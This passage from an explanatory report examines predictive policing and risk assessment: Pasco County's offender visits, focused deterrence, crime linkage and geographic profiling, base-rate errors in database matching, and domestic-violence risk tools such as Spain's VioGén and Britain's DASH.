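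The review recommended written rules for selection, a way for people to find out they were listed and to appeal, and no minimum number of names. The police ended LASER in April 2019, a month after the review came out.

### Home visits in Pasco County

In Pasco County, Florida, deputies visited people on an offender list far more often than others. Sheriff Chris Nocco introduced what he called intelligence-led policing after taking office in 2011. *Targeted*, a Tampa Bay Times investigation by Kathleen McGrory and Neil Bedi (2020), described how his office chose people and what happened to them.

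A formula gave people points for each arrest, even if prosecutors had dropped the charges, and for being a suspect. The score rose further for missing a court date, breaking probation, or appearing in at least five police reports, even as a witness or victim. Analysts then chose about 100 "prolific offenders" by hand from the people with the highest scores. Almost 1,000 people became targets over five years, and at least one in ten was under 18.

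Deputies went to their homes repeatedly, sometimes at night, and usually without a warrant or evidence of a particular crime. A former deputy summed up the instruction as "Make their lives miserable until they move or sue." Deputies visited one 15-year-old boy at least 21 times between September 2019 and January 2020. His only charges were for stealing motorised bicycles from carports, and a juvenile probation officer was already supervising him.

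Deputies also pressured people who had no score, by issuing fines for overgrown grass and missing house numbers and by arresting relatives during visits. A prediction about one person can therefore burden others in the household, as a place forecast can burden people who live on the street.

The sheriff's office defended the programme and credited it with a large fall in burglary and theft. McGrory and Bedi found similar falls in property crime in the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby, while violent crime rose in Pasco but in none of the others. This is a simple comparison, but it gives no sign that the visits worked.

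Four residents sued in 2021 with the help of the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm. One of them, Robert Jones, was the father of a teenager on the list, and the family had left the county to escape the visits. The sheriff's office, which had already stopped the programme, settled in December 2024, paying $105,000 and admitting that it had violated the plaintiffs' constitutional rights.

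The Pasco formula was no more sophisticated than Burgess's, and the worst harm did not depend on its accuracy. Fining a boy's parents over their lawn would have been unjustified even if the list had been perfectly accurate. But the list gave deputies a reason to return to a house where they had no crime to investigate.

### Warnings combined with help

The strongest argument for identifying people at high risk comes from focused deterrence, which combines a warning to stop the violence with an offer of help. Boston's Operation Ceasefire, which began in 1996, is the standard example. Police, probation officers and outreach workers identified the gangs behind most of the city's youth killings and called their members to meetings. Gang members were told that if one of them killed someone, the authorities would pursue that person's whole gang by every legal means, even for minor offences. Social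 workers and clergy offered help with work, schooling and treatment.

This could work even if nobody can predict which member will shoot. Young men in a gang may carry guns mostly because they fear other gangs. A credible threat to all of them at once gives each a reason to restrain his friends. It also gives someone who wants to avoid a fight an excuse that doesn't make him look weak.

In *Problem-Oriented Policing, Deterrence, and Youth Violence*, Anthony Braga and colleagues (2001) found that monthly youth homicides in Boston fell by 63 per cent after the programme began. Killings were falling in many American cities at the time, but the researchers found that Boston's drop was distinct from the trends in most of the others. In *Attention Felons*, Andrew Papachristos, Tracey Meares and Jeffrey Fagan (2007) studied a Chicago programme that invited recently released parolees and probationers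 with a history of gun violence to similar meetings. Homicide in the police districts involved fell by about 37 per cent.

*Focused Deterrence Strategies and Crime Control*, a 2018 review by Braga, David Weisburd and Brandon Turchan, combined 24 evaluations and found a moderate overall reduction in crime. None was a randomised trial, and the more rigorous ones found smaller effects. Cities often start such a programme when violence is unusually high, so some of the improvement may have happened anyway. The threat to punish a whole group is also unfair to a member who had no part in the killing and couldn't have prevented it.

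Even so, this is far better evidence than anyone has for the Chicago list or LASER. It supports combining warnings, enforcement and help, not using a score to choose people. In Boston, officers and outreach workers identified gangs from their own knowledge, and the Chicago meetings relied on convictions and known histories. Custom Notifications borrowed the form of these programmes, but the 2013 pilot shows that police can have a list without an effective programme to go with it. Researchers in Chicago later built a model that predicts only who will be shot, so that the people it identifies can be offered help instead of enforcement.

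### Homicide research in Britain

The British Ministry of Justice has also studied whether data can identify people who may kill. The civil liberties group Statewatch revealed the research in April 2025, after obtaining documents under freedom of information law. The ministry first called the project the Homicide Prediction Project, then renamed it "sharing data to improve risk assessment". The project began under the previous government and used records from the probation service and from police, including Greater Manchester Police.

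Statewatch and the ministry disagree about whose records the project used. Statewatch says the data covered people with no conviction, including victims of domestic violence, and that the documents list information on mental health, addiction, self-harm and disability. The ministry said it used only data about people with at least one conviction. It described the project as research into whether adding police data could improve its existing risk assessments of people on probation, and promised to publish a report.

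Improving an existing assessment is a more modest aim than finding future killers in the whole population, and seems more likely to succeed. England and Wales have fewer than 600 homicides a year among about 60 million people, or roughly one per 100,000. That is about a fiftieth of the base rate in the invented city, so a model that was just as good at telling the two groups apart would have a precision of less than 0.1 per cent. The base rate is higher among people on probation, but still low. Using health data may also discourage some people from asking for treatment for addiction or self-harm, if asking can increase their risk score.

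### Bank records and traffic stops

In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed that the US Border Patrol was choosing drivers for police to stop partly based on their financial activity. The units involved, called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, pass information to local police, who stop people whom nobody suspects of a specific crime.

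The name became public through a criminal case. In May 2026 a Montana Highway Patrol sergeant stopped Kyle Olson as he drove across the state, citing an obstructed number plate. Officers tested Olson's blood and charged him with driving under the influence. They later added a charge of possessing marijuana with intent to distribute. During the case, Olson received a document written by Border Patrol analyst Matthew Phelps, which he shared with 404 Media.

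Phelps wrote that he had seen signs of "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity" in law enforcement databases. He had also looked at Olson's arrests and criminal history before he passed the information to the sergeant, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*. *The Highway Tip Sheet* (Uncovered Investigates, 2026) quotes the sergeant's report that Phelps had identified a vehicle with "indicators of possible narcotics trafficking".

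404 Media found teams in two of the Border Patrol's 20 sectors, Spokane on the Canadian border and Laredo on the Mexican one. Customs and Border Protection, the agency that runs the Border Patrol, would not say whether there were others. A spokesperson told 404 Media that the Border Patrol uses "intelligence-informed analysis and planning to support national security operations" and that it follows the law and privacy rules. The agency declined to describe its methods or data sources, saying that disclosure could compromise investigations and endanger agents. It also wouldn't say what financial activity it monitors or whether it gets warrants. In October, *CBP's Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*, published by the American privacy group EPIC, called on lawmakers to rein in the practice.

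It is unclear how much of this is prediction by software. Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units To Find Drivers* (2026) describes the government as feeding bank records in bulk to an algorithm, but the published parts of Phelps's document show only that an analyst looked at databases and saw a pattern. An algorithm could have flagged Olson first, or the analyst could have started with a tip. The Border Patrol does use software to select drivers in a related programme. PBS's *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (2025), an Associated Press investigation, reports that cameras record number plates across the country and an algorithm flags vehicles by their route, origin and destination.

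The aim also differs from that of the Chicago list, which concerned crimes that might happen within 18 months. An analyst who thinks a driver is carrying drugs is guessing at a crime already under way. But the base-rate problem is the same, because very few drivers are traffickers and many honest people have unusual finances. Someone who is paid in cash or sends money to relatives might look suspicious to a system designed to find drug money.

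The marijuana found in Olson's car doesn't show that the method is accurate. To calculate its precision, we would need to know how many drivers police stopped on the teams' information and how many of them had committed no crime. The Olson case became public because prosecutors brought charges and had to disclose documents to the defence. A driver whom police search and release gets no such documents, and may still believe the stop was about a number plate.

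## How does finding the author of a past crime differ from predicting an offender?

Suspect identification, RAND's third category, starts with a crime that has already happened, so police only have to work out who did it. RAND compares the methods to the board game Clue (Cluedo in Britain). Investigators gather information about the crime and about past offenders in the area, look for matches and rule people out.

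### Linking crimes by behaviour

Crime linkage is the search for crimes that the same person committed. DNA or fingerprints can link crimes almost with certainty, as *A Statistical Approach to Crime Linkage* (2014) notes, but many offenders leave neither. Analysts then compare behaviour, such as how the offender approached the victim and whether he used a weapon. This works only if each offender acts similarly from one crime to the next and differently enough from other offenders.

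In Britain, a section of the National Crime Agency does this work for serious sexual offences by strangers, using a database of about 37,000 cases. Zhan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Binary Encoded Crime Linkage Analysis Using Siamese Network*, trained a neural network on the agency's data. The network takes up to 446 yes-or-no facts about each offence and compresses them into eight numbers. In training, it learns to give similar numbers to crimes by the same offender and different numbers to other crimes. The score for a pair of crimes is

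score = exp(−D / 3.33)

where D is the distance between their two sets of numbers. A pair with identical numbers scores 1. A pair 5 apart, the minimum gap that the training aims for between unrelated crimes, scores 0.22.

On cases from the same years as the training data, the best version scored a linked pair above an unlinked pair 84 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for logistic regression. Newer cases were much harder to link. The 1,165 solved offences from 2021 to 2025 make 678,030 possible pairs, of which only 68 shared an offender. One version of the model found 29 of the 68 and wrongly flagged 97,013 other pairs. A flagged pair was about three times as likely to be a real link as a random pair, but the model flagged more than 3,300 false links for every real one.

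Analysts don't have to check all of those pairs, because they start from one offence and read down a ranked list. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) watched six of the agency's analysts use such a tool on real cases. For each of 20 possible links, the tool showed a probability and five factors behind it, such as the distance between the crimes and the difference in the victims' ages. In 12 of the 16 sessions, the analysts opened a separate table of recorded behaviour at least ten times to check the suggestions. They also noticed that one of the tool's charts was wrong.

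This suggests the analysts did not simply accept the computer's answer, though people may check more carefully when researchers are watching. The study can't show how often the tool finds a link, because its design guaranteed that every list contained one. Zhan and colleagues also warn that models learn mostly from solved series, so they may work less well for the kinds of offender police rarely catch.

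### Working back to a home address

Once investigators have linked a series of crimes, geographic profiling can estimate where the offender lives or has another base, such as a workplace. Kim Rossmo, then a detective in Vancouver, developed the best-known method in the 1990s. It relies on distance decay, the tendency of offenders to commit fewer crimes the farther they are from home. It also assumes a buffer zone, a small area around the home where the offender avoids committing crimes.

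The software lays a grid over the map and scores each cell as a possible home. Kun (2011), in *Serial Killers*, explains the formula, which becomes simpler with the settings that Rossmo recommended and that Spaulding and Morris, in *cgt_profile*, use as defaults. Let d be the distance from the cell to a crime and B the radius of the buffer zone. For each crime, the cell receives

1 / d^1.2 if d is greater than B

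1 / (2B − d)^1.2 if d is B or less

The software adds up these points over all the crimes in the series. With a buffer of 1 kilometre, one crime gives a cell the following points.

| Distance from the crime | Points |
|---|---|
| 0.2 km | 0.49 |
| 1 km | 1.00 |
| 2 km | 0.44 |
| 3 km | 0.27 |

Suppose there are three crimes. A cell 1 kilometre from one and 2 kilometres from the other two scores about 1.87. A cell only 200 metres from one but 3 kilometres from the other two scores about 1.03. Police would search the first cell before the second.

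Researchers often measure accuracy by how much of the map police would have to search, starting with the highest-scoring areas, before they reached the offender's home. Emeno and Bennell report in *The effectiveness of calibrated versus default distance decay functions for geographic profiling* that with Rossmo's program, police would have had to search an average of 6 per cent of the map in a set of serial murder cases. But Rossmo had chosen cases that suited the method and left out killers who travelled into the area from elsewhere. With a rival program, Dragnet, the figure was 11 per cent for 79 American serial killers, whose cases were not selected in this way.

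Software may not be necessary, since Emeno and Bennell cite studies in which simply marking the centre of the crimes worked as well. But Bennell (2010) found that students who had learned about distance decay still made worse predictions than most of the algorithms.

Geographic profiling is less useful for some ordinary crimes. Emeno and Bennell tested it on solved cases in Glendale, Arizona. With one standard formula, the median error was about 0.6 miles for burglars but 4 miles for car thieves, and a circle with a 4-mile radius covers almost as much ground as the whole city. The test included only 15 car thieves, nearly half of whom were "commuters", who offend away from the area where they live. Police have no reliable way to recognise a commuter during an investigation. *Improving Mathematical Approaches to Geographic Profiling* describes another test, on home burglaries in Baltimore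 County, in which the search area contained the offender's home in 70 per cent of cases but in only 47 per cent of those involving commuters. Profiling also helped little in the hunt for the snipers who attacked people around Washington in 2002, because they never stayed at one base for long.

In 1998, police in Lafayette, Louisiana, had thousands of suspects for a series of rapes and hired Rossmo to help narrow the list. The first search of the list didn't find the rapist. Police later received a new name, Randy Comeaux, a sheriff's deputy. His address at the time of the rapes was inside the high-risk zone in Rossmo's profile, according to Popular Science's *The Hound of the Data Points*, which gave police a reason to look at him more closely. Officers followed him, collected a cigarette butt he had thrown away, and identified him by matching the DNA on it to the rapist's.

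Geographic profiling can also start with people in police records and work towards a single crime. Curtis-Ham, Bernasco and colleagues (2022) tested this with 16,388 people in New Zealand in *A new Geographic Profiling Suspect Mapping And Ranking Technique for crime investigations*. Their program maps the places police associate with each person, including past and present homes, relatives' homes and the sites of earlier offences, and gives more weight to places the person has visited often or recently. It ranked the offender first in 20 per cent of home burglaries and 4 per cent of commercial robberies, whereas a random choice would be right about 0.006 per cent of the time.

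The team doubts that police could match those rates in practice. Everyone in the pool had committed one of the types of crime in the study, and the culprit was always among them. Even so, in four out of five burglaries, the person at the top of the list was not the burglar. The program also uses places where someone has been a victim or a witness, so being burgled could move a person up the list of suspects for a nearby burglary.

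### Searching cameras and joined databases

Sensor records can show who was near a crime. In 2013, RAND suggested searching number-plate camera records for a car that had been near several burglaries in a series. It also suggested checking whether anyone with a GPS ankle tag had been close to a crime, though this can only find people who already wear one.

Suppose a county has 500,000 cars, and cameras record 5,000 of them, or 1 per cent, near each of three burglaries. If innocent drivers moved at random, about 50 of their cars would be recorded near both of the first two burglaries, but an average of only 0.5 near all three. On that assumption, a car recorded near all three would look very suspicious. But a courier or a nurse who works nearby may pass all three places every day, so the actual number of innocent matches could be much higher.

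Police can also search the records of several agencies at once. RAND describes a Baltimore case in which a gang member was killed and the only clue was distant video of the likely killers boarding a train. Officers searched for the victim's known enemies and narrowed the list to members of a rival gang based in the direction the train was going. RAND also mentions a tool that IBM was developing for police in Miami, which ranked robbery suspects by comparing a description with past offenders who lived or worked nearby. It reportedly worked well if the robber had been prosecuted for robbery before. The tool wouldn't list a first-time robber, and it could repeatedly list a man who gave up robbery years ago.

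### Why most matches can be wrong

Suppose police have a description that fits only one in 100,000 innocent people. They run it against a database of 2,000,000 people and get about 20 innocent matches. If the culprit is in the database too, there are about 21 matches, and each has about a 1 in 21 chance of being the right person.

Without other evidence, a person who matches has a 20 in 21 chance of being innocent. The first figure is easily misread as putting that chance at only 1 in 100,000. The table shows how the result changes with the way police use the description.

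| What police do | Expected innocent matches | Chance that a match is the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| Search 2,000,000 people, including the culprit | 20 | 5% |
| Do the same search with only an even chance that the culprit is in the data | 20 | 2% |
| Search with the culprit in the data, then apply a second clue that fits 1 in 50 innocent people | 0.4 | 71% |
| Check ten people, one of whom is the culprit | 0.00009 | Over 99.9% |

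The description is weak evidence when police use it to search millions of records, but strong evidence when they use it to check a few people they found another way. A second clue helps a lot if it is independent of the first, but large shoe prints add little to a description that already specifies a tall man.

### What police can check

A detective with 21 matches can investigate each of them. Some may have been in prison or at work that night, and DNA or stolen goods may identify the culprit among the rest. Analysts can test an offender list as a whole, but they can't check each person on it this way, because the predicted crime hasn't happened. If it never happens, police can still claim that their visits prevented it.

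An investigation also usually ends, either because police rule someone out or because a court reaches a verdict. In Pasco County, deputies could keep returning to a boy's home because there was no crime they could clear him of. The difference is smaller when a case stays unsolved for years, or when police keep a former suspect's details and find him again in the next search.

The main harm from suspect identification is a wrong accusation. It can be worse than any of the usual consequences of being on an offender list, because an innocent person may go to prison while the culprit remains free. Being able to check a match protects people only if police look for evidence that could clear them. A detective who has misunderstood the "1 in 100,000" figure may treat a weak alibi as confirmation of guilt. RAND leaves open how certain a match should be before police take different kinds of action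 against a suspect.

A geographic profile is a map that names nobody, but police use it to decide which named people to investigate first, so it doesn't fit well into RAND's contrast between labelling places and labelling people.

### One platform for past and future crimes

These protections depend on police investigating a particular crime, but a data platform can search for people without one. Suppose a burglar in a grey van has broken into three shops. To identify suspects, an analyst searches for people with a burglary arrest and a grey van that cameras recorded near all three shops. If the analyst removes the shops from the search, the platform returns everyone with a burglary arrest and a grey van. This is close to an offender list, and police could set an alert for whenever one of those vans passes a camera.

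In 2013, RAND suggested adding risk scores to joined databases so that the system would automatically alert officers when they met a high-risk offender from another area. At the time, it knew of no major project that had done so.

Companies now sell search platforms for both purposes. According to Spitler's *Fighting Pre-Crime?*, the American company Palantir has marketed its platform, Gotham, to police as able to pinpoint where crimes may happen. Other companies sell similar tools for identifying suspects. One of them, SoundThinking, which took over PredPol's customers, announced in October 2025 that its search tool, CrimeTracer, was expanding from investigations to use across whole police agencies. *New Technology, Old Injustice* (Ferris and Lyall, 2025) reports that three of Germany's 16 states were using Palantir's systems, despite a 2023 constitutional court ruling against two states'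 laws on such platforms.

Using past crimes to anticipate the next one can be reasonable. When Susan Smith, a co-author of RAND's guide, was a police analyst in Shawnee, Kansas, a group was breaking into change machines at car washes. She predicted that they would strike one of three places that weekend, just after dusk. An officer waited at one of them, and the group arrived within ten minutes. Smith's forecast concerned people whom police had already connected to a series of crimes, and the officer could see whether it was right.

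A search for everyone who resembles a burglar has no such basis. Spitler warns that police can often use the information these platforms gather without any oversight. If officers had to enter a case number for every search, a supervisor or a court could at least later tell whether they had been investigating a crime or looking for people who might commit one.

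## How do police assess who is at risk of domestic violence?

When a woman tells police that her partner has beaten her, they already know who is in danger and from whom, without searching a city's records as they would to draw up an offender list. They have to estimate whether he will attack her again, how soon and how badly. Police therefore assess victims most often in domestic abuse cases, more than in gun violence, where the next person shot may never have spoken to them.

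The base rate is also far higher than in most predictions about people. Many men who have attacked a partner do it again, whereas very few adults shoot anyone in a given year. And police have a reason to act even if the forecast is wrong, because a crime has probably already happened.

Spain has one of the largest systems, VioGén, which covers women abused by a male partner or former partner. It began in July 2007. By January 2025 it had handled more than 831,500 women and 7.1 million risk assessments, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025), the part of the Interior Ministry that sets VioGén's rules. It had 106,992 active cases on 31 October 2026, according to *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (Elia, 2026).

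### From questions to protection

The current version, VioGén-2, dates from October 2024, and a new police protocol for it took effect in mid-2025. Under the protocol, officers complete a first assessment before the woman leaves the police station, even if she doesn't want to make a complaint.

The form is always filled in by an officer, not the woman. The questions cover present and past violence, the man, the woman, any children in her care, and aggravating circumstances. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes a form with 35 questions, such as whether the couple had economic problems and whether the man had shown controlling behaviour. The officer answers each question with yes, no or not known, and should check the answer against other sources, such as witnesses, relatives and police records. Officers have up to 72 hours to correct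 the assessment before it becomes final.

The software combines the answers and compares the result with fixed cut-offs to assign one of four risk levels. The full formula isn't public. In a made-up example, a death threat might add four points, a recent separation two and jealousy one, with medium risk starting at six. A woman who reports all three would score seven, enough for medium risk. If the officer marked the death threat as "not known" and that answer added no points, she would score three and be rated low risk. Under the protocol, officers should keep unknown answers to a minimum.

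VioGén-2 doesn't use machine learning, and its cut-offs don't change as cases accumulate. This could matter legally, because the EU's AI Act treats AI tools that assess someone's risk of becoming a crime victim as high-risk systems.

The level determines what police must do. Each level adds to the measures below it.

| Level | Active cases, October 2026 | Time limit for later reassessments | Main measures |
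|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 89,541 | 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 | Emergency numbers, safety advice, contact by phone or in person |
| Medium | 16,405 | 30 days | Interview in person, occasional checks at home and work, escorts to court if there is a risk |
| High | 1,026 | 7 days | Frequent random surveillance of the man, a request for an electronic tag |
| Extreme | 20 | 72 hours | Permanent police protection for the woman, intensive monitoring of the man |

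Officers can raise the risk level if they know something the form doesn't cover, but they can't lower it. The prosecutor and judge receive the level and the answers it is based on, and only a judge can impose a restraining order or an electronic tag.

The software separately checks for combinations of answers associated with very serious or lethal violence. If it finds one, it marks the case as being of "special relevance" and recommends further assessment through the courts. Another check flags cases in which children may be in danger.

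The new protocol also removed a fifth level, "not appreciated", which meant that a woman faced no more risk than the general population. Some women at that level later suffered serious attacks. Low risk now means the average risk among women who report abuse, which is a more accurate description. Police also have to wait longer before closing some cases. For example, if a woman's risk was medium or higher at any point in the previous three months, they must supervise the case for at least three more months.

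### How often a low rating is wrong

Much of the evidence on accuracy comes from people who helped to build the system. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, by González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, gives the Interior Ministry's account of the forms. In 2016 López Ossorio and other colleagues published a test of an earlier version on 407 women. The form flagged 85 per cent of the women whose partners abused them again within three months, and correctly cleared about 54 per cent of the others.

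Suppose 100 of 1,000 women will be attacked again within three months. At those rates, the form would flag 85 of them, along with 417 of the other 900. About 17 per cent of the women it flagged would be attacked again, compared with 3 per cent of those it cleared. This would make the form useful for deciding who should receive an inexpensive precaution.

The present system may catch fewer than 85 per cent of repeat attacks. At the rates in that test, the form would flag about half of the women assessed, but only 16 per cent of active cases in October 2026 were above low risk. Part of the difference comes from women whose risk fell at later assessments, but the cut-offs may also be stricter now than in the test.

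The Interior Ministry's figures on repeat abuse are more worrying. In 2024, The Star reported that 8 per cent of women at the old "not appreciated" level and 14 per cent of those at low risk had reported further harm. These figures include only women who went back to the police, and a woman who felt ignored the first time may not have reported the next attack.

The results at the higher risk levels are also hard to interpret, because a correct rating can look like a false positive when protection prevents the violence. The same can happen with a burglary forecast when patrols prevent the burglary.

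According to The Star, VioGén has reduced repeat attacks overall. That is plausible, but the 2004 Spanish law that led to VioGén also created specialist courts, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the risk score from that of the other measures.

### Women killed after a low rating

In 2022, Lobna Hemid reported her husband to police in Madrid. The police's risk assessment software rated her risk as low, and she went home without further protection. Her husband spent the night in custody and was released the next day. Seven weeks later, he stabbed her to death and killed himself.

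AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) describes a case from Castellón in which a psychologist named Itziar P. gave the police recordings of her husband in February 2018. In one, he said, "We will all end up dead and me in jail". The risk assessment again came out low. Seven months later he killed their two young daughters and himself. The prediction about the mother was in effect also a prediction about her children, which is why a separate warning for children matters.

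These cases show that the system can miss an obvious danger, but not how often it does, because a list of killings leaves out all the women at low risk whom nobody attacked.

The Star reports that a judicial review covered 98 killings of women whom police had assessed with VioGén, and that 55 of these women (56 per cent) had been rated at low or negligible risk. In 2024, about 83 per cent of all active cases had those ratings. If the same share applied throughout the period of the killings, women with low or negligible ratings were killed at about a quarter of the rate of the others. So the score seems to help identify women at greater risk, even though more than half of those killed had low or negligible ratings. This is a rough calculation, since it compares killings from several years with a count of cases from one.

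The regional government of Madrid has made a weaker version of the argument, pointing out that three of the last four women killed there since October 2025 had low ratings. Four deaths are too few to show whether the score works, and with 84 per cent of cases nationally at low risk, we would expect about three of any four women to have a low rating even if police assigned the levels at random.

*Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* (López Quiroga, 2026) reports that the Madrid region asked for an urgent review of VioGén's algorithms in October 2026 because only 1 per cent of active cases were at high or extreme risk. That share alone isn't evidence of error. But the Interior Ministry also counted 14,037 cases of special relevance that month, against 1,046 at high or extreme risk. This means roughly 13,000 women had a warning of potentially lethal violence but a risk level of medium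 or low. Both results can be right, because the risk level concerns the chance of any new attack and the warning concerns how severe an attack might be. However, most of the protection depends on the risk level, so a woman with a small chance of being killed may get less protection than a woman with a large chance of a minor attack.

The recommended second assessment may not happen quickly either. *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* (Bolaños, 2026) reports that the units that assess victims are overloaded in some places and don't exist in others. The senior prosecutor interviewed for the article still considers VioGén-2 a good tool.

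Errors may also be more common for some groups of women than others. In a research poster, Martínez, García and colleagues found that, among killed women who had made an earlier complaint, five times as many were born abroad as in Spain. They used this to challenge the assumption that foreign-born women suffer less repeat abuse after a first complaint. To measure bias in the score, researchers would also need to know how many women in each group complained and what ratings they got.

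Partners or former partners had killed 47 women in 2026 by 23 November. Only 13 of the women had made an earlier complaint, so no questionnaire could have helped the other 34. Eight of the 47 had restraining orders in force when they died. A court had already recognised the danger to these women, but the orders failed to keep the men away.

### Who makes the decision

Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, offered to examine VioGén from the inside for free, but the ministry didn't take up the offer. Eticas instead used public data and interviews that it arranged with the Ana Bella Foundation, an organisation of survivors. Its report, *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), found that among women who were later killed, those without children had tended to receive lower scores than mothers. Without access to the full records, Eticas couldn't establish how common such errors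 were among all the women assessed.

Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that officers keep the system's automatic result in 95 per cent of cases, and concludes that in practice they leave the decision to the algorithm.

The 95 per cent figure fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because officers would also leave most results alone if most of them were reasonable. A better test would compare women whose risk level officers raised with similar women whose level they left unchanged. If the first group suffered more attacks despite the extra protection, the officers' judgement would be adding useful information. Officers also influence the result before they decide whether to override it, since they choose how to put the questions, whether to believe the answers, and how hard to look for a witness.

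The police protocol warns that women reporting abuse may be confused, play down the harm or even blame themselves. A woman who has just left her husband might say no when asked about threats because he is outside in the car. The software can't correct for that, but an officer who notices her hesitation can raise the risk level.

Judges can also rely on risk scores. Since 2010, courts in the Basque Country have received the results of EPV-R, a separate questionnaire that police there use. In *Judging the algorithm*, Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos (2022) argue that judges lack the training to interpret these results. A judge who sees "low risk" may not realise that it only means low compared with other women who have reported abuse.

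### DASH in Britain

Most British police forces adopted a questionnaire called DASH (Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment and Honour-Based Violence) from 2009. The police version has 27 questions, on subjects such as strangulation, stalking, pregnancy and threats to kill. The officer reads the answers and grades the risk as standard, medium or high, whereas VioGén produces a level automatically. A high grade usually leads to support from a specialist adviser and a meeting where police, health, housing and other services plan how to protect the victim.

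*Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases* (Grogger, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tested these grades on records from Greater Manchester Police. Officers had graded the risk as standard or medium in nearly nine out of ten cases where violence recurred.

They then compared the officers' grades with the simplest possible forecast, which uses only the base rate. Since most victims don't report another violent attack, that forecast predicts that nobody will. The officers' grades were less accurate overall. People whom officers didn't grade as high risk were attacked again about as often as victims in general, so a grade below high gave almost no information about a victim's risk.

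Machine-learning models using the same answers predicted better than the officers' grades did, assuming that missing an attack is worse than raising a false alarm. The answers therefore contained useful information that the grades did not capture. Models that used the previous two years of criminal history did better still, and adding the questionnaire barely improved their predictions.

Emily Turner, Gavin Brown and Juanjo Medina-Ariza reached a similar result in 2022 using 350,000 incidents from a large British force. Their model ranked a case of partner abuse that recurred above one that didn't about 75 per cent of the time. The most useful information was about earlier offences and earlier abuse, especially how recent the last incident was, while the DASH answers contributed almost nothing.

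This is strong evidence against using DASH grades to rank victims, but not against asking the questions, because a conversation about strangulation may persuade a woman to leave or lead an officer to charge a more serious offence. Police records contain little about a man nobody has reported before, which limits models based on them. These models are also trained to predict further calls to the police rather than further violence itself.

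The Manchester researchers propose using both methods in sequence. According to LSE's *Artificial intelligence could help protect victims of domestic violence*, a computer could search the records while the caller is still on the line and help set the priority of the call. A second, more sensitive assessment would then separate real dangers from false alarms.

British reform has so far relied more on better questions and trained people. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards in England and Wales, developed DARA for front-line officers to use instead of DASH. Officers using DARA ask how often certain behaviour happens, not just whether it has happened, so that they can recognise a pattern of control even when there is no recent injury. In 2025 Jess Phillips, the minister responsible for tackling violence against women, said she thought DASH didn't work, but that services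 had to make the best of it until there was something better. That February, five forces began placing domestic abuse specialists in emergency control rooms. The policy is known as Raneem's Law, after Raneem Oudeh, whose former husband killed her and her mother in 2018 after she had repeatedly called the police.

### Predicting a killing

The Danger Assessment, which the American nursing researcher Jacquelyn Campbell first developed in the 1980s, estimates a woman's risk of being killed rather than her risk of any further assault. She first marks the dates of past abuse on a calendar, which can help her see whether it is getting worse. She then answers 20 yes-or-no questions. Some answers, such as those about guns and recent separation, carry extra points. A total below 8 means "variable danger", and 18 or more means "extreme danger".

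Campbell and her colleagues revised the questions after comparing 310 women whose partners had killed them with 324 abused women who had not been killed. They then tested the new version on 194 women who had survived an attempted killing. A survivor scored higher than another abused woman about 90 per cent of the time.

Killings are rare even among abused women, so that result doesn't mean that 90 per cent of the women with high scores are in mortal danger. Nearly all of them will be false positives, as on a list of likely shooters. Police can use the score to decide who needs help first, but it doesn't establish that a particular woman's partner will kill her.

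### Where to set the threshold

Since a missed warning is usually much worse than an unneeded offer of help, the threshold for help should be low. If p is the chance of another attack, C is the cost of protecting someone who didn't need it, and L is the cost of failing to protect someone who did, then protection is worthwhile when

p > C / (C + L)

If intervening needlessly is as bad as missing an attack, police should act when an attack is more likely than not. If a missed attack is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 9 per cent, and if it is 100 times as bad, to 1 per cent. These thresholds assume that protection prevents every attack. If it prevents only some, the threshold has to be higher.

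If failing to help a woman who is harmed again counts as ten times as bad as helping one who isn't, Spanish women rated low risk would on average qualify for help, since 14 per cent of them reported further harm. This supports the decision to abolish the "not appreciated" level and keep in touch with everyone. But police couldn't guard them all, because if guarding one woman around the clock takes five officers, guarding everyone with an active case would take more than half a million.

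The threshold therefore has to vary with the intervention. Maryland's short questionnaire, which is based on the Danger Assessment, leads to a phone call with a counsellor, and it flags people very readily. When Jill Messing and colleagues tested it in Oklahoma in 2017, it identified about 93 per cent of the women who later suffered near-lethal violence, but correctly cleared only about 21 per cent of the others. That many false alarms would make it useless for choosing whom to guard, but they are acceptable when deciding who should speak to a counsellor.

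False positives can still harm women who don't want officers at their door, particularly those who fear losing their home, their children or their right to stay in the country. The Spanish protocol allows police to close a case when a woman repeatedly refuses protection, but only if the risk is low or medium and no court order is in force. At higher risk levels, police continue the protection even if she objects. That is easier to defend when her partner may be pressuring her to refuse, but officers can't always tell whether he is.

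The man faces a different harm. RAND worries about labelling people as likely offenders, and every VioGén case labels someone this way, even though its purpose is to protect someone else. If the risk is rated high, police may watch his movements and ask prosecutors to seek an electronic tag. With a threshold of 9 per cent, about ten out of eleven men just above it would not attack again. Those odds justify calling the woman, offering her a refuge or driving past her house, but not locking up the man or barring him from his home. Those measures should depend on evidence of what he has done and on a hearing where he can answer it.

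## Can people at risk of being shot be found and helped?

Police usually know who is in danger and who is dangerous in a domestic violence case, but in street shootings the same young man may be both. A man who has been shot may take revenge or start carrying a gun, and a man who shoots someone makes enemies who may shoot back. Criminologists call this the victim-offender overlap. They have found it in various countries and for many types of crime, according to *Intimate Partner Violence Against Men in Germany*.

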